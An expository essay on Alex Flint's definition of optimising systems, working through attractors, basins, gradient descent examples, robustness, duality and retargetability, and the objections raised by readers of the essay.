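# The ground of optimisation: how a process can drive a system to a target without an explicit goal

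## Optimisation without a goal: the question and the terms it needs

In everyday speech, to optimise something is to make it as good as possible for some purpose. Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of theoretical AI safety that studies what agents and goals are, use the word more widely, for processes that bring a system into a narrow range of outcomes from many starting points, whether or not anybody wants those outcomes. Philosophers of biology and researchers in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals) have long studied the same behaviour, usually under the name goal-directedness.

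A ball dropped anywhere in a steep valley rolls to the bottom and stops. Many trees cut at the base of the trunk sprout a new trunk and grow back to full size. A computer program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess still reaches the right number if someone changes the guess to 3 halfway through. People pursuing an aim behave similarly. A shopper who finds the road to the shop closed takes another road. The question is whether the ball, the tree and the program have anything important in common with the shopper, or whether the likeness is only superficial.

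The phrase "ground of optimisation" comes from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020), published on the forum LessWrong. Flint proposed that optimisation is the tendency of a whole system to evolve towards a small set of states despite disturbances, and that there is no need to identify a separate part of the system that does the optimising.

The psychologist William James sharply distinguished between such cases in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), in a passage that The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* reproduces. Iron filings move toward a magnet much as Romeo moves toward Juliet. But if a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings stay pressed against it forever, whereas Romeo will climb a wall that blocks his way. Similarly, air bubbles rising through water get trapped under an upturned jar, but a frog in the same position swims back down and around the rim. Romeo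 and the frog vary their paths to reach a fixed end, while the filings and bubbles follow a fixed path and reach the end only if nothing happens to block it.

By this test the ball belongs with the filings, since a fence across the slope stops it. The tree and the program are harder to classify. A tree replaces lost limbs but dies in poisoned soil, and the program recovers from a change to its guess but not from most changes to its code. James's examples show how many kinds of interference a process can get past, which seems to be a matter of degree. They do not show that the frog has a mental picture of the surface.

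### Three senses of "optimisation"

In mathematics and computer science, an optimisation problem consists of an objective function, which is a quantity to maximise or minimise, and a feasible region, which is the set of permitted answers. One example is to find the positive number *x* that minimises (*x*² − 2)². The answer is the square root of two, and an optimisation algorithm is a procedure that outputs this answer or something close to it. The problem does not involve time, since the square root of two minimises the function whether or not anyone computes it. The researcher John Wentworth made this point in a comment on Flint's essay. A program could differentiate the function symbolically, solve for where the slope is zero and print the result, without approaching the answer gradually.

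Engineers use "optimisation" to mean improving an artefact or a procedure so that it serves a purpose better. In Flint's example, the managers of a nail factory might judge it by how many nails it makes relative to the cost of its inputs. This standard comes from the people who want the nails, and neighbours who wanted a quiet factory would rank the same changes differently.

The puzzle about goals arises from the physical sense of optimisation, which covers any process in which some part of the world moves from a wide range of possible arrangements into a narrow one. This includes instances of the mathematical and engineering senses, because a computer running a minimisation algorithm is a physical object whose memory cells pass from many possible contents to a few, and a team of people rebuilding a factory is also a physical system. Alex Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*,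 accordingly declines to define optimisation as numerical minimisation, but keeps a computer doing numerical minimisation as one of the examples. Calling a process optimisation in the physical sense does not imply that its result is good, so boulders collecting at the bottom of a crater qualify even though being there does not benefit them.

### States, trajectories and attractors

Dynamical systems theory provides terms for describing such processes. A dynamical system is a set of possible states together with a rule for how each state changes over time. The set of states is called the configuration space, or state space. A state must include all the information needed to determine what happens next under the rule. The state of a ball in a valley therefore includes its velocity as well as its position, since a ball at the lowest point may be at rest or moving.

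Consider a system with six states, A to F, and a rule that acts once a second. State A changes into B, B into C, and C into itself, so a system that reaches C stays there. D changes into E, E into F, and F back into E.

A trajectory is the sequence of states that follows from a given start. From A it runs A, B, C, C and so on; from D it runs D, E, F, E, F and so on. An attractor is a set of states that the system approaches from nearby states and then stays in. State C is a fixed point, the simplest kind of attractor, while E and F together form another kind, a cycle. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system ends up in that attractor, including the attractor's own states. The basin of C is A, B and C, and the basin of the cycle is D, E and F.

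Only one arrow leaves each state, but more than one may arrive, as at E, which receives arrows from D and F. This merging makes convergence possible. If exactly one arrow arrived at every state, the six states would form closed loops, and no two starting points would ever lead to the same place.

Every finite deterministic system must reach some such ending. DDLab's *State-space and basins of attraction*, a short guide to networks of this type, explains that a trajectory must eventually revisit a state, and from then on it repeats itself. Settling therefore cannot be what distinguishes optimisation, and more must depend on how large the basin is compared with the attractor and on what happens when something disturbs the system.

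A repeating path is an attractor, in the sense that matters for convergence, only if neighbouring states lead to it. DDLab uses the term more broadly and counts a closed loop as an attractor even if no other state leads into it. If D changed into B instead of E, for example, E and F would still alternate, but a system knocked out of that pair would never return. An idealised satellite behaves similarly. Flint gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle (an attracting cycle in a continuous system), but observes elsewhere in the essay that a nudged satellite takes up a new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one. The second description is correct, so the orbit is not a limit cycle.

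A perturbation is a change that something outside the system makes to its state while it is running. If a perturbation moves the original six-state system from C to A, the system is back in C two seconds later. If it moves the system from C to D, the system settles into the cycle and stays there until another perturbation moves it. The rule is the same in both cases, but the outcome depends on whether the new state lies in the old basin.

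A small disturbance can move a system out of an attractor even when the attractor's basin is large. In *Dynamics of attractor transitions in Boolean networks under noise*, Min, Choi and Laubenbacher (2025) studied this in Boolean networks, a standard model of gene regulation. Each node in a Boolean network is 0 or 1, and a rule sets its next value from the current values of the nodes connected to it. A network with three nodes has eight states, and one with twenty has more than a million. In a three-node example, the state (1,1,0) changes into (1,0,0) and then into (0,0,0), which is a fixed point. Flipping the first node of (0,0,0) gives (1,0,0), from which the network returns to (0,0,0) in one step.

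Min and colleagues measured an attractor's stability by flipping one node at a time in each of its states and counting how often the network returned to the same attractor. They compared this with resetting every node at random. After a random reset, the chance of landing in a given attractor equals the share of the configuration space that its basin occupies. After single flips, random networks of twenty nodes returned to their original attractors more often, on average, than basin sizes would predict. The six-state system shows how this can happen. The basin of C is half of the configuration space, so a random reset leads to C half the time. But if the only perturbations are ones that turn C into A or B, the system returns to C every time. A claim that a process is robust therefore means little unless it specifies the perturbations.

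### Represented goals and described targets

None of these terms refers to a goal. State B changes into C because the rule maps B to C, not in order to reach C. Yet someone who watched the system return to C after a few disturbances might well call C its goal.

Marvin Minsky (1986), in *Intentions*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, attributes the impression that a process has a goal to the person watching it. A rolling ball appears to try to get round obstacles, and someone who had never heard of gravity might think its goal was to move down. Minsky compares the ball with Builder, a simple mechanism that stacks blocks. If someone knocks down its tower, Builder builds another. It overcomes harder obstacles than the ball does, but it only finds blocks and puts them on top of other blocks. Minsky concludes that having a goal requires both persistence and an image or description of the wanted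 state. A mechanism with both, which Minsky calls a difference-engine, keeps working until the outcome it represents comes about.

A represented goal is something inside a system that stands for an outcome and helps guide the system towards it. A described target is a set of states that an observer picks out because the system tends to end up there, whether or not anything inside the system stands for it. Representation does not require consciousness. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes one way representation can work, in which a system has an inner state that represents the goal, compares this with its actual state, and alters the actual state accordingly.

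Behaviour can be a poor guide to which of the two an observer is looking at. Okasha discusses *Portia*, a hunting spider that, after appearing to survey the ground carefully, makes long detours around obstacles and loses sight of its prey. It seems to plan its route, but experiments showed that it instead chooses a direction at each moment by a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of vision. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a more discriminating test. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then conditions the rat so that it no longer values that food. If the rat keeps pressing, the pressing is a habit. If it stops, the behaviour depends on what the outcome is now worth to the rat, which is some evidence that the rat represents the outcome.

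This distinction applies differently to the three examples at the start. Nothing in the ball represents the bottom of the valley. The program's calculation is based on the condition that the answer's square should equal two. That condition is arguably a description of the wanted result in Minsky's sense, even though the program does not contain the digits of the square root of two. The tree is a contested case. Some philosophers hold that genes represent the finished organism, though Okasha notes that this is more controversial than the claim that the states of a cognitive system represent the world.

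Minsky doesn't think this distinction is worth defending. He notes that we can predict a rolling ball perfectly by treating it as a difference-engine whose goal is to reduce its own energy, a result that goes back to d'Alembert in the eighteenth century, and he regards the question of what such things "really" want as futile. This seems too quick, because two descriptions may predict the ball's path equally well while only one is true of what is inside it, and investigation can sometimes tell such descriptions apart, as with the spider. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen (2022) instead identifies a goal with a kind of attractor that is far from equilibrium, meaning roughly that a flow of energy or matter has to sustain it. The system compensates for perturbations as long as they leave it in the same basin of attraction, and this requires neither conscious intention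 nor a future state acting on the present. This defines goal-directedness, the property of behaving as if aimed at an end, but leaves open whether anything represents that end.

Altair represents the direction of an optimising process by a state ordering, a ranking of states from less to more optimised, and insists that the ranking need not be anybody's preference. In Altair's view, biological evolution is an optimising process with no target written down anywhere. But an observer who describes a target by choosing the ranking after the event can make any process look successful by putting whatever happened at the top. Altair acknowledges this problem in reply to a reader.

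So it is not obvious what makes a process an optimising one. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a reference page from a research group in agent foundations, describes optimisation as steering the future into a smaller region of the state space, and notes that researchers agree on neither a formal nor an intuitive definition. A second question is how physical processes such as friction, feedback or natural selection can bring many starting points to a few ends, and what resources this takes. The remaining question is whether optimisation needs an agent, a system that chooses actions for their expected results. Dovetail treats agents as a special type of optimising process and a ball rolling into a valley as another type. An earlier definition by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, as Flint reports it, starts from an agent's preferences and counts an outcome as optimised when it ranks high among them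 and would be unlikely to arise spontaneously.

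## Systems that converge on a target: Flint's definition and its examples

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a target configuration set from any starting point in a larger set of configurations, its basin of attraction, and that still tends towards the same target set despite perturbations. The definition does not start from an agent or its preferences.

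Flint's definition requires a system to reach its target from a broad range of starting points. A row of dominoes that ends by tipping a marble into a cup does not qualify, because it works only from one careful arrangement. If someone moves a domino in the middle by ten centimetres, the marble stays where it is.

The target set must also be smaller than the basin. This requirement excludes systems that stay as they are, such as water in a capped bottle. It also excludes the universe as a whole, or at best makes it an extremely weak case, because nearly all of the universe's possible states resemble its final one. Flint does not say how much smaller the target set has to be.

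A reader of the essay pointed out that the phrase "tends to evolve towards" could mean either reaching the target set or only getting closer to it, and that getting closer requires a way to measure the distance between configurations. Most of Flint's examples fit either meaning, as long as the target set includes configurations near enough to the ideal one.

The last clause concerns changes made while the process is running. A review posted under the essay calls this clause redundant, since a system that is still in its basin after a perturbation will converge anyway. That is correct if the description of the basin covers everything a perturbation might alter. In practice, people describe a basin by one or two variables, such as the position of a ball, and the clause then reminds them to check the others, such as the ball's shape.

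Flint applies the definition to a physical system that contains everything involved in the process, such as both the builders and the bricks, or both the computer and the number it is calculating. He does not use the more familiar division into an optimiser and an object that it pushes towards a goal, partly because some systems that clearly converge, such as trees, have no part that pushes the rest. Another reason is that the object often cannot change by itself. If the configuration space of a program contained only its possible answers, whatever changes the answer would lie outside the system. Flint therefore takes the configurations of a running program to be the possible arrangements of the atoms in the computer. The target set is the arrangements in which certain memory cells hold the right answer, and the basin is the arrangements in which a working computer is running the right code.

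### A program that finds a square root

Flint's first example is a program that looks for the number *x* at which (*x*² − 2)² is smallest. It uses gradient descent, a method that repeatedly calculates the slope of a function at the current guess and moves the guess a little way downhill. The slope of this function is 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and the program multiplies it by a step size of 0.001. Each update therefore replaces *x* with

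*x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2).

At a starting guess of 1, the slope is 4 × 1 × (1 − 2) = −4. The negative sign means the function falls as *x* increases, so the program raises the guess by 0.004, to 1.004. The next update takes it to about 1.008, and after 100 updates it is about 1.29. Near the square root of two, the slope is roughly sixteen times the remaining error, so each update removes about 1.6 per cent of that error. The guess approaches 1.41421356... without reaching it exactly. The program stops when the slope is within one hundred-millionth of zero, which takes about 1,300 updates.

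Suppose someone pauses the program after 100 updates and overwrites the guess with 3. The slope at 3 is 4 × 3 × 7 = 84, so the next update lowers the guess by 0.084, to 2.916. The one after that lowers it to about 2.84. A hundred updates after the interruption, the guess is about 1.54 and now approaching the answer from above. The interruption makes the run about eighty updates longer.

The program recovers from interruptions without special instructions because it calculates each update from the current guess alone. If someone types in a 3 halfway through, the program continues just as it would have if it had started at 3.

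Most software is different. If someone overwrites an important variable while a web server is handling a request, the server will probably crash or return the wrong result.

Flint originally wrote that, given enough time, the interrupted program would produce the same output as an undisturbed one, down to the last bit. When a reader asked about the last digit, Flint accepted that most numerical algorithms are not that stable. In Flint's own code, the stopping rule alone makes the outputs differ in the ninth decimal place, because the undisturbed run stops just below the root and the interrupted run stops just above it. The example still satisfies the definition if the target set is a very narrow interval around the root.

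### Where the basin ends

The essay also says that the initial guess can be any number. This is not quite true, and the exceptions are useful because they allow an exact calculation of where a basin ends. In *The Map Behind the Flow*, Hofmann (2026) worked out which starting points converge under gradient descent on a function that differs from Flint's only in scale. Rescaling those results gives the limits on the initial guess in Flint's program.

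Each update multiplies the guess by 1.008 − 0.004*x*². For a guess between 0 and about 15.9, this factor is positive, so the guess stays positive and eventually settles at the positive root. Above 15.9, the factor is negative, so the guess changes sign. Above about 22.4, the factor is less than −1, so every update flips the sign of the guess and increases its magnitude.

| Starting guess | After one update | Eventual result |
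|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004 | +1.414 |
| 15 | 1.62 | +1.414 |
| 16 | −0.256 | −1.414 |
| 22 | −20.4 | +1.414 |
| 23 | −25.5 | Grows without limit |
| 0 | 0 | Stays at 0 |
| −1 | −1.004 | −1.414 |

A guess of zero never changes because the function has a local maximum there, so the slope is flat. Flint's program stops whenever the slope is nearly flat, so if it starts at zero, it stops immediately and returns 0. Nearby guesses move away from zero. A guess of 0.01, for example, grows by about 0.8 per cent per update at first and ends up at the positive root.

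Flint's definition requires convergence from *any* point in the basin, so the basin cannot include zero. Mathematicians often use a looser standard that ignores such isolated exceptions. In *On the Concept of Attractor*, Milnor (1985) observed that there was no agreement on the best definition of an attractor, and proposed one based on where most points go. His definition requires that a randomly chosen starting point have a positive chance of ending up in the set, and that no smaller closed part of the set attract essentially the same points.

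The negative root minimises the function just as well as the positive one, although it is not what people usually mean by the square root of two. If the target set contains both roots, the basin is everything between −22.4 and 22.4, apart from zero and the isolated guesses that lead to zero. If it contains only the positive root, the basin splits into separate intervals, including one from 0 to 15.9 and another from about 21.0 to 22.1. Ever narrower intervals follow, crowding together just below 22.4, and there are others among the negative numbers.

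Near the boundary, a tiny change in the starting guess can switch the outcome from one root to the other. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) examines a more intricate case, in which the boundary of the region of convergence is a fractal, a shape that shows new detail at every magnification.

The edge also depends on the step size. With a step size of 0.1 instead of 0.001, it moves from 22.4 to about 2.6, so overwriting the guess with 3 would make it grow without limit. Above a step size of 0.125, the program no longer settles on a root, even if it starts very close to one. At 0.14, for example, it can end up alternating between about 1.12 and 1.59.

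Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues proved in *From Stability to Chaos* (2023) that gradient descent on a related class of problems goes through five phases as the step size increases. At the smallest step sizes, the error shrinks at every step. At larger ones, it still disappears but sometimes rises along the way. As the step size increases further, the process becomes periodic, then chaotic, and finally diverges. The function that the program is supposed to minimise is the same at every step size, so knowing what a program is for is not enough to tell whether it is an optimising system, which depends on its dynamics.

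Flint calls the outer limit of a basin its rim, and says that an optimising system "dies" when it goes beyond its rim. The essay extends this to life on Earth as a whole, describing an existential catastrophe as life passing beyond the rim of its basin.

### A house, a ball and a tree

In an example involving people, Flint imagines a sealed chamber containing food, sleeping quarters, lighting, a power source, construction materials, a blueprint, and builders with suitable instructions and incentives. If nobody interferes, the chamber will end up containing a house that matches the blueprint. If someone removes a few walls and moves some of the materials at night, the builders will correct this the next day.

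The target set consists of the configurations in which the materials form the planned house. The basin consists of the arrangements of living, capable builders and usable materials from which the house still gets built. The basin has limits, because scrambling the atoms in the chamber thoroughly enough would leave no builders or no usable materials.

Flint includes the builders in the system, so the same terms describe both the construction of the house and the square-root program. Viewed from outside the chamber, the builders' decisions are part of how its contents change, just as the program's updates are part of how the computer's state changes. The blueprint represents the intended result, but the definition doesn't require any such representation.

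A ball in a valley is the example in which nothing represents the result. The basin is every position in the valley from which the ball rolls to the bottom. The ball still gets there if someone moves it or changes its velocity on the way, but not if someone reshapes it into a cube. If the valley has several low points, all of them are in the target set, so a push may change which one the ball reaches without keeping it from the target set.

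Many people would hesitate to call the ball an optimiser. Dovetail counts it as one, though its page *Defining optimization* describes simple attractors as boring optimisers. Including the ball seems an acceptable drawback of a definition based on convergence. Excluding it would require another condition, such as a represented goal, which might also exclude the tree.

Flint's tree example uses a sealed region of space 100 metres along each side, with fertile soil at the bottom and a suitable atmosphere above. Most of the possible arrangements of the atoms in this region are a uniform haze of gas. A minute fraction contain soil, and a still smaller fraction contain a living tree. The basin is the set of arrangements that contain a living tree, from a seed in the ground to a large tree. The target set is the arrangements in which the tree has reached its maximum size, which is limited because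 a tree can only transport sugars so far up and down its trunk.

The target set contains an enormous number of arrangements, since branches can fork and leaves can sprout in many different places. Removing leaves or cutting off a branch will probably change the tree's final shape, but the tree will still grow to full size. Flint counts this as recovery because the tree only needs to reach some arrangement in the set.

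### Billiard balls and satellites

Flint contrasts these examples with a billiard table on which several balls are moving and colliding. The balls will eventually come to rest, but if someone moves one of them a few inches before then, they will probably stop in a very different arrangement. Flint concludes that there is no set of target configurations towards which the balls evolve despite perturbations, so the table fails the last clause of the definition.

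This conclusion depends on counting each resting arrangement as a separate outcome. If all the states in which every ball is at rest count as one target, the system does converge on it, since the balls come to rest from almost any start and do so again after someone disturbs them. Flint conceded in a reply to a reader that the table qualifies in one sense, as does a ball rolling down a hill. The concession seems right, because a tree qualifies even though its branches may finish in any of a great many arrangements.

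An idealised satellite orbiting the Earth fails Flint's definition for another reason. A small push permanently shifts it into a slightly different orbit. If the target set is the original orbit, no state outside that orbit leads into it, so the system has no larger basin from which to converge.

The satellite shows that remaining near a set of states is different from moving towards it. In a mathematical example from Milnor, a point on a plane is surrounded by infinitely many circles that shrink towards it. Every point on a circle stays fixed, while anything between two circles drifts outwards. Something that starts close to the centre stays close, because it cannot cross the next circle, but nothing moves to the centre from elsewhere. Some earlier definitions would have called the central point an attractor, and Milnor rejected them partly for this reason.

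The opposite can also happen, as in another of Milnor's examples, where points move anticlockwise around a circle, except for one that stays fixed. A point that starts slightly clockwise of the fixed point approaches it directly, but one that starts slightly anticlockwise first moves away, travels almost all the way round, and approaches from the other side. The fixed point attracts everything on the circle, even though a small push can send the system a long way from it. Under Flint's definition, this would be recovery, because the definition doesn't limit how far a system may stray or how long it may take to return.

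### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Because so many systems satisfy the definition, Flint proposes three ways to compare them. The first is robustness, which is how many kinds of perturbation a system can absorb while still evolving towards its target set, and how large they can be. For the square-root program, one kind of perturbation is a change to the guess, and the program can absorb changes of up to about 22.4 in either direction.

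The ball is robust to changes in its position and velocity, within the limits of the valley, but not to most changes in its shape. A tree is robust to a wider variety of changes. It can gather resources in many environments and regrow after losing leaves, branches or even its whole trunk. Flint wrote in 2020 that no man-made system could recover from comparable damage. Machines tend to be robust in some respects and extremely fragile in others. A self-driving car can still reach its destination if someone moves it to another part of the road, but not if someone alters critical parts of the code in its memory.

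Flint gives no formula for combining the number of kinds of perturbation with their size. One system is clearly more robust than another if it can absorb every perturbation the other can, and more. When each can absorb something the other cannot, the definition does not determine which is more robust.

Duality is the extent to which a system divides into an engine that optimises and an object that it optimises. A robot moving a vase has high duality, since the robot is clearly the engine and the vase the object. Flint notes that highly dualistic systems may tolerate many changes to the object but few to the engine. The robot may cope well if someone moves the vase, but many small changes to its circuits will disable it.

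A tree has low duality because no separate part of it acts as the engine. DNA resembles an engine in that it stays the same while the tree grows, and small changes to it can be disastrous. But every cell has a copy, and damaging a few copies makes little difference to the tree's growth. DNA also does nothing without the rest of the cell to make proteins from it, and the cells depend on the whole tree to collect water, energy and nutrients. Natural selection may explain how trees came to exist, but it isn't the engine either, because it is not a process inside the sealed region that makes this particular tree grow.

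The essay does not classify the ball as engine or object. The division is largely a matter of choice, because the ball's roundness and weight contribute to its movement as much as the valley's slope does. One could call the valley the engine and the ball the object, since the slope determines where the ball goes.

Duality is not a reliable test for whether a system contains something like an AI. A reader noted that a well-designed AI should keep working if one of its servers fails or some of its data becomes corrupted, so its engine would not be fragile. Flint agreed, and thought that the AI systems of the time were highly dualistic because they relied on computing hardware that the surrounding world left mostly undisturbed, but that future systems could be built to restore themselves after damage.

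The third property is retargetability. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new target set and leave it equally robust. The square-root program is retargetable because changing the 2 in (*x*² − 2) to a 3, in the line that calculates the slope, makes it find the square root of three instead. The change is microscopic, since 2 and 3 differ by a single binary digit, and it hardly moves the outer limit of the program's basin, which remains about 22.4.

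Some small changes alter the target without having this effect. If someone makes the step size negative, the program moves the guess uphill, and zero becomes an attractor and the new target set. The basin is much smaller, since only guesses between −1.414 and 1.414 lead to zero, and guesses outside that range grow without limit in magnitude.

A robot that carries a vase to a particular place is also highly retargetable, because a few changes to its memory can make it carry the vase somewhere else. The ball is not, because making it roll to a different place would require reshaping the valley, which takes more than a microscopic change.

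Flint puts the tree in between. Giving a grown tree leaves of a new shape would mean changing the DNA in all of its cells at once. But a change to the DNA of the single fertilised cell from which a tree develops will pass into all of its later cells, and some such changes would alter the leaves without weakening the tree. How easy a system is to retarget may therefore depend on when the change is made.

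Where the change occurs in the system also matters. Another reader of the essay suggested that it is easier to retarget an agent by interfering with its sensors than with the parts that carry out its actions. In the reader's example of a heating system with a thermostat, turning up the dial makes the room warmer, but so does tampering with the temperature sensor to make it read too low. If it reads two degrees too low, the heating will hold the room two degrees above the dial setting.

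### Adding a robot to the valley

Flint next puts an intelligent robot in the valley with the ball and gives it the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. The basin and target set for the ball's position are the same as before, but the system can withstand more. A fence across the slope stops a ball moved only by gravity, whereas a capable robot can lift the ball over it. The robot might also deal with obstacles its builders hadn't thought of.

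A ball alone in a valley and a ball in the same valley with a robot differ in the way William James's iron filings and Romeo do. Flint treats this difference as a matter of degree. A series of systems could lie between the ball alone and the ball with a very capable robot, each able to overcome a few more obstacles than the last, and in Flint's view optimisation does not begin at any particular point in the series.

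The robot makes the system more robust to fences, but it also adds parts that can go wrong, which opens the system to new kinds of perturbation. Few microscopic changes to the ball or the valley would keep the ball from reaching the bottom, but changing a single bit in the robot's memory might disable the robot.

How much these perturbations matter depends on what they do to the robot. If someone cuts its wires and it simply stops working, the ball can still roll to the bottom by itself, as long as the robot is not in the way. The system is then about as robust as it was without a robot, and it fails only if an obstacle such as a fence also blocks the ball.

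A change that reverses the robot's goal but leaves it working is worse. In Flint's example, a flipped sign in a critical calculation makes the robot move the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. The combined system is still an optimising system, but its target set is now at the top of the valley. Gravity alone would have taken the ball to the bottom, but the robot counteracts it. The more kinds of obstacle the robot can overcome, the harder it is to get the ball back down without first repairing or disabling the robot.

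## How the verdict depends on the way a system is described

To apply Flint's definition, somebody has to decide what belongs to the system, which variables make up its state, which outcomes count as the target and which changes count as perturbations. Different decisions can give different verdicts on the same object, even though its behaviour, such as a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, does not depend on who is watching. If a suitable choice could produce any verdict at all, we would learn very little about a system from calling it an "optimising system", because the label would mainly reflect how we had described it.

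### The bottle cap

The best-known hard case comes from Daniel Filan's essay *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, in which he gives the researcher Abram Demski much of the credit for it. A bottle cap keeps water in a small region, as the bottle's owner wants, when the water could otherwise end up almost anywhere. A definition based only on outcomes might therefore count the cap as an optimiser, although it is just a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in.

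Flint gives two reasons for excluding the capped bottle. First, the target set, in which all the water is inside, is no smaller than the basin, because only arrangements with all the water already inside lead to it. Second, if someone moves a molecule outside, nothing brings it back. Flint notes that these reasons are equivalent, since if stray molecules did return, the basin would include arrangements with molecules outside.

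A researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, whose comments a colleague posted under Flint's essay, objected that Flint had excluded the bottle only by his choice of basin. Suppose the bottle stands in a sealed room and its cap lets water molecules in but not out. (A passive cap could not keep this up at a uniform temperature without breaking the second law of thermodynamics, so assume the cap has a power supply.) Molecules in the room eventually hit the cap and get trapped, until all the water is in the bottle. This is an optimising system. But if the basin includes only the arrangements with all the water inside, it coincides with the target, and the bottle is excluded just as it would be with an ordinary cap.

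The best reply is that the configuration space, the rule and the target together determine the basin, which is the set of states that lead to the target, so nobody can choose it separately. With an ordinary cap, the basin is just the target, while with the one-way cap it also includes arrangements with molecules anywhere in the room. The Johns Hopkins researcher came close to this reply by suggesting that a proper description should allow for a basin larger than the target and let the system's behaviour determine whether it is larger. A description that leaves the room out of the configuration space omits the states in which the two caps behave differently.

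The verdict still depends on the choice of target. If someone warms one side of an ordinary capped bottle, its temperature evens out again, and if someone squeezes it lightly, it springs back. So the bottle is an optimising system with respect to its temperature, though not with respect to where its water is. Another reader observed that a metal bar also evolves towards a uniform temperature from any uneven one that doesn't vaporise it.

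It seems best to accept this. A claim that something is an optimising system must then specify a target, a basin and a range of perturbations. Once it does, its truth doesn't depend on who makes it. In a later review of the bottle-cap essay, Filan described agency as a mechanical fact about how a system works, which suggests that the system's inner workings matter as well as its behaviour.

### The falling satellite

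Flint does not count an orbiting satellite as an optimising system because a push leaves it in a new orbit. The Johns Hopkins researcher replied that a satellite does converge if the target is wreckage on the ground. In a low orbit, drag from the thin upper atmosphere slows the satellite until it falls. A push may change when and where it falls, but it will still fall unless the push is hard enough to send it away from the Earth.

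Many satellites carry thrusters to hold their orbits. If the thrusters are part of the system and the target is the original orbit, the satellite converges on that orbit, and drag is a perturbation that the thrusters correct. If the target is wreckage, drag drives the convergence and the thrusters hinder it.

Both descriptions can be true of one satellite, which holds its orbit while its fuel lasts and falls afterwards. Flint considers adding a time limit to the definition for a similar reason, because builders in a sealed chamber will finish their house, but eventually their power will run out and the house will decay. Another option is to assume an outside source of power. *Defining optimization* suggests that optimisation may be a temporary property of a trajectory, since many physical systems eventually pass through their whole state space.

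Only a change that comes from outside the system should count as a perturbation. The Johns Hopkins researcher imagines a frictionless billiard table with pockets, on which the balls bounce until they have all dropped in, unless some settle into a repeating path that misses the pockets. He or she then treats friction as a perturbation and concludes that a real table also tends towards having every ball in a pocket, even though the balls usually stop first. By that reasoning, a car parked on a hill tends towards the bottom, with its brakes as the perturbation. But friction acts on the balls at every moment according to the same rule, so it is part of the system's dynamics.

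### Counting states

The target set has to be smaller than the basin. Flint suggested, in reply to a reader, measuring the degree of optimisation by comparing their sizes. Another reader pointed out that adding variables that do nothing except reset themselves can inflate this measure.

In a system where state A changes into B, B into C, and C into itself, the target is C and its basin is the three states that lead there. Adding *n* binary variables that each reset to 0 at every step still leaves a single target state, C with all the variables at 0, but makes the basin 2ⁿ times as large. Ten variables increase it from 3 states to 3,072. Even for a rock that never moves, attaching twenty such variables makes more than a million states lead to one.

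Flint requires configurations to be physical, which rules out purely imaginary variables. A description that gives the rock switches that reset themselves is false unless the rock has them, in which case the rock and its switches do bring a million states to one. Ordinary irrelevant details cause no trouble. A lamp that stays on or off, however someone left it, doubles both the basin and the target, so their ratio stays the same.

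The reader's other example, a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0, is harder to dismiss. The program reduces 256 possible values to one if the variable has 8 bits, and about 18 billion billion if it has 64, yet the task is hardly any more difficult. The reader suggested either choosing the simplest adequate configuration space, while admitting that observers may disagree about what is simple, or counting how many other systems share the same target. Choosing the simplest space doesn't help here, because all 64 bits exist and the program resets all of them. The ratio of basin to target measures how many starting points end up at the target, not how hard it was to bring them there.

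Sizes also depend on how finely an observer distinguishes states. If someone shakes a box of 100 coins thoroughly, the number of heads will probably be between 40 and 60. That range covers 21 of the 101 possible totals, but more than 96 per cent of the ways the individual coins can land. The metal bar is a more extreme case. A uniform temperature is one of countless possible temperature profiles, but nearly all arrangements of the bar's energy among its atoms give it an almost uniform temperature.

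In physics, a macrostate is a set of detailed arrangements that look the same at a coarser level. Flint counts detailed arrangements, so by this measure the universe's drift towards high entropy is extremely weak optimisation at best. The reader who brought up the metal bar prefers to count macrostates, because those are what people care about. The Johns Hopkins researcher argues that a system that gets nearly everything into its target should count as a strong optimiser, however large the target.

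Flint's way of counting seems better for this purpose. If a target contains 96 per cent of all arrangements, then 96 per cent of randomly chosen starting points are already in it, so ending up there is little evidence that the system is optimising.

### A target set or an ordering

In a comment on Flint's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo described a traveller who wants to go as fast as possible. The traveller has no target set of states, because at any speed they will try to go faster. Similarly, one of Flint's own examples is a person trying to make money, who has no final bank balance to reach. Flint remarks that this case has a gradient instead of a fixed point.

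Ngo also argued that once the definition includes a measure of closeness to the target, separating target from non-target states adds little. Ngo suggested keeping the perturbations but replacing the target set with a utility function, which assigns a number to every state. In a review of the essay, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, also preferred a gradation of states.

A target set is a very simple ordering, with one rank for states in the set and a lower one for all others. Altair's *Draft introduction to optimization* includes an example of this kind and one of an ordering with many ranks. For a rocket bringing samples back from another planet, states with the samples safely on Earth rank at the top, and almost all others are equally bad. For a probe rolling down a crater, the lower the position, the better it ranks.

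Dovetail defines an optimising system as one whose trajectory goes up a given state ordering. *Order-theoretic optimization* explains that this definition takes very little mathematical structure. The ordering must determine which of two states is greater, and if *a* is below *b* and *b* is below *c*, then *a* must be below *c*. Time needs only a before and an after. Theorems that assume so little should apply to many kinds of system. But an ordering can show only that two trajectories both go up, not which goes up more strongly. Comparing their strength requires more structure, such as a probability for each state.

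Flint worried that any system would have some ordering that fits it. Ngo replied with the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone moves the rock outside the box, it stays there, so the only ordering that fits is one that ranks all states equally. Flint agreed, and compared such an ordering to a target set that includes every state, for which the degree of optimisation is zero.

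Ngo was right that not every system keeps moving up some ordering of its states. A system that alternates between states E and F cannot, because F would have to rank above E and E above F. But Flint's worry applies to a great many systems, because any trajectory that never returns to an earlier state moves up an ordering that ranks later states above earlier ones.

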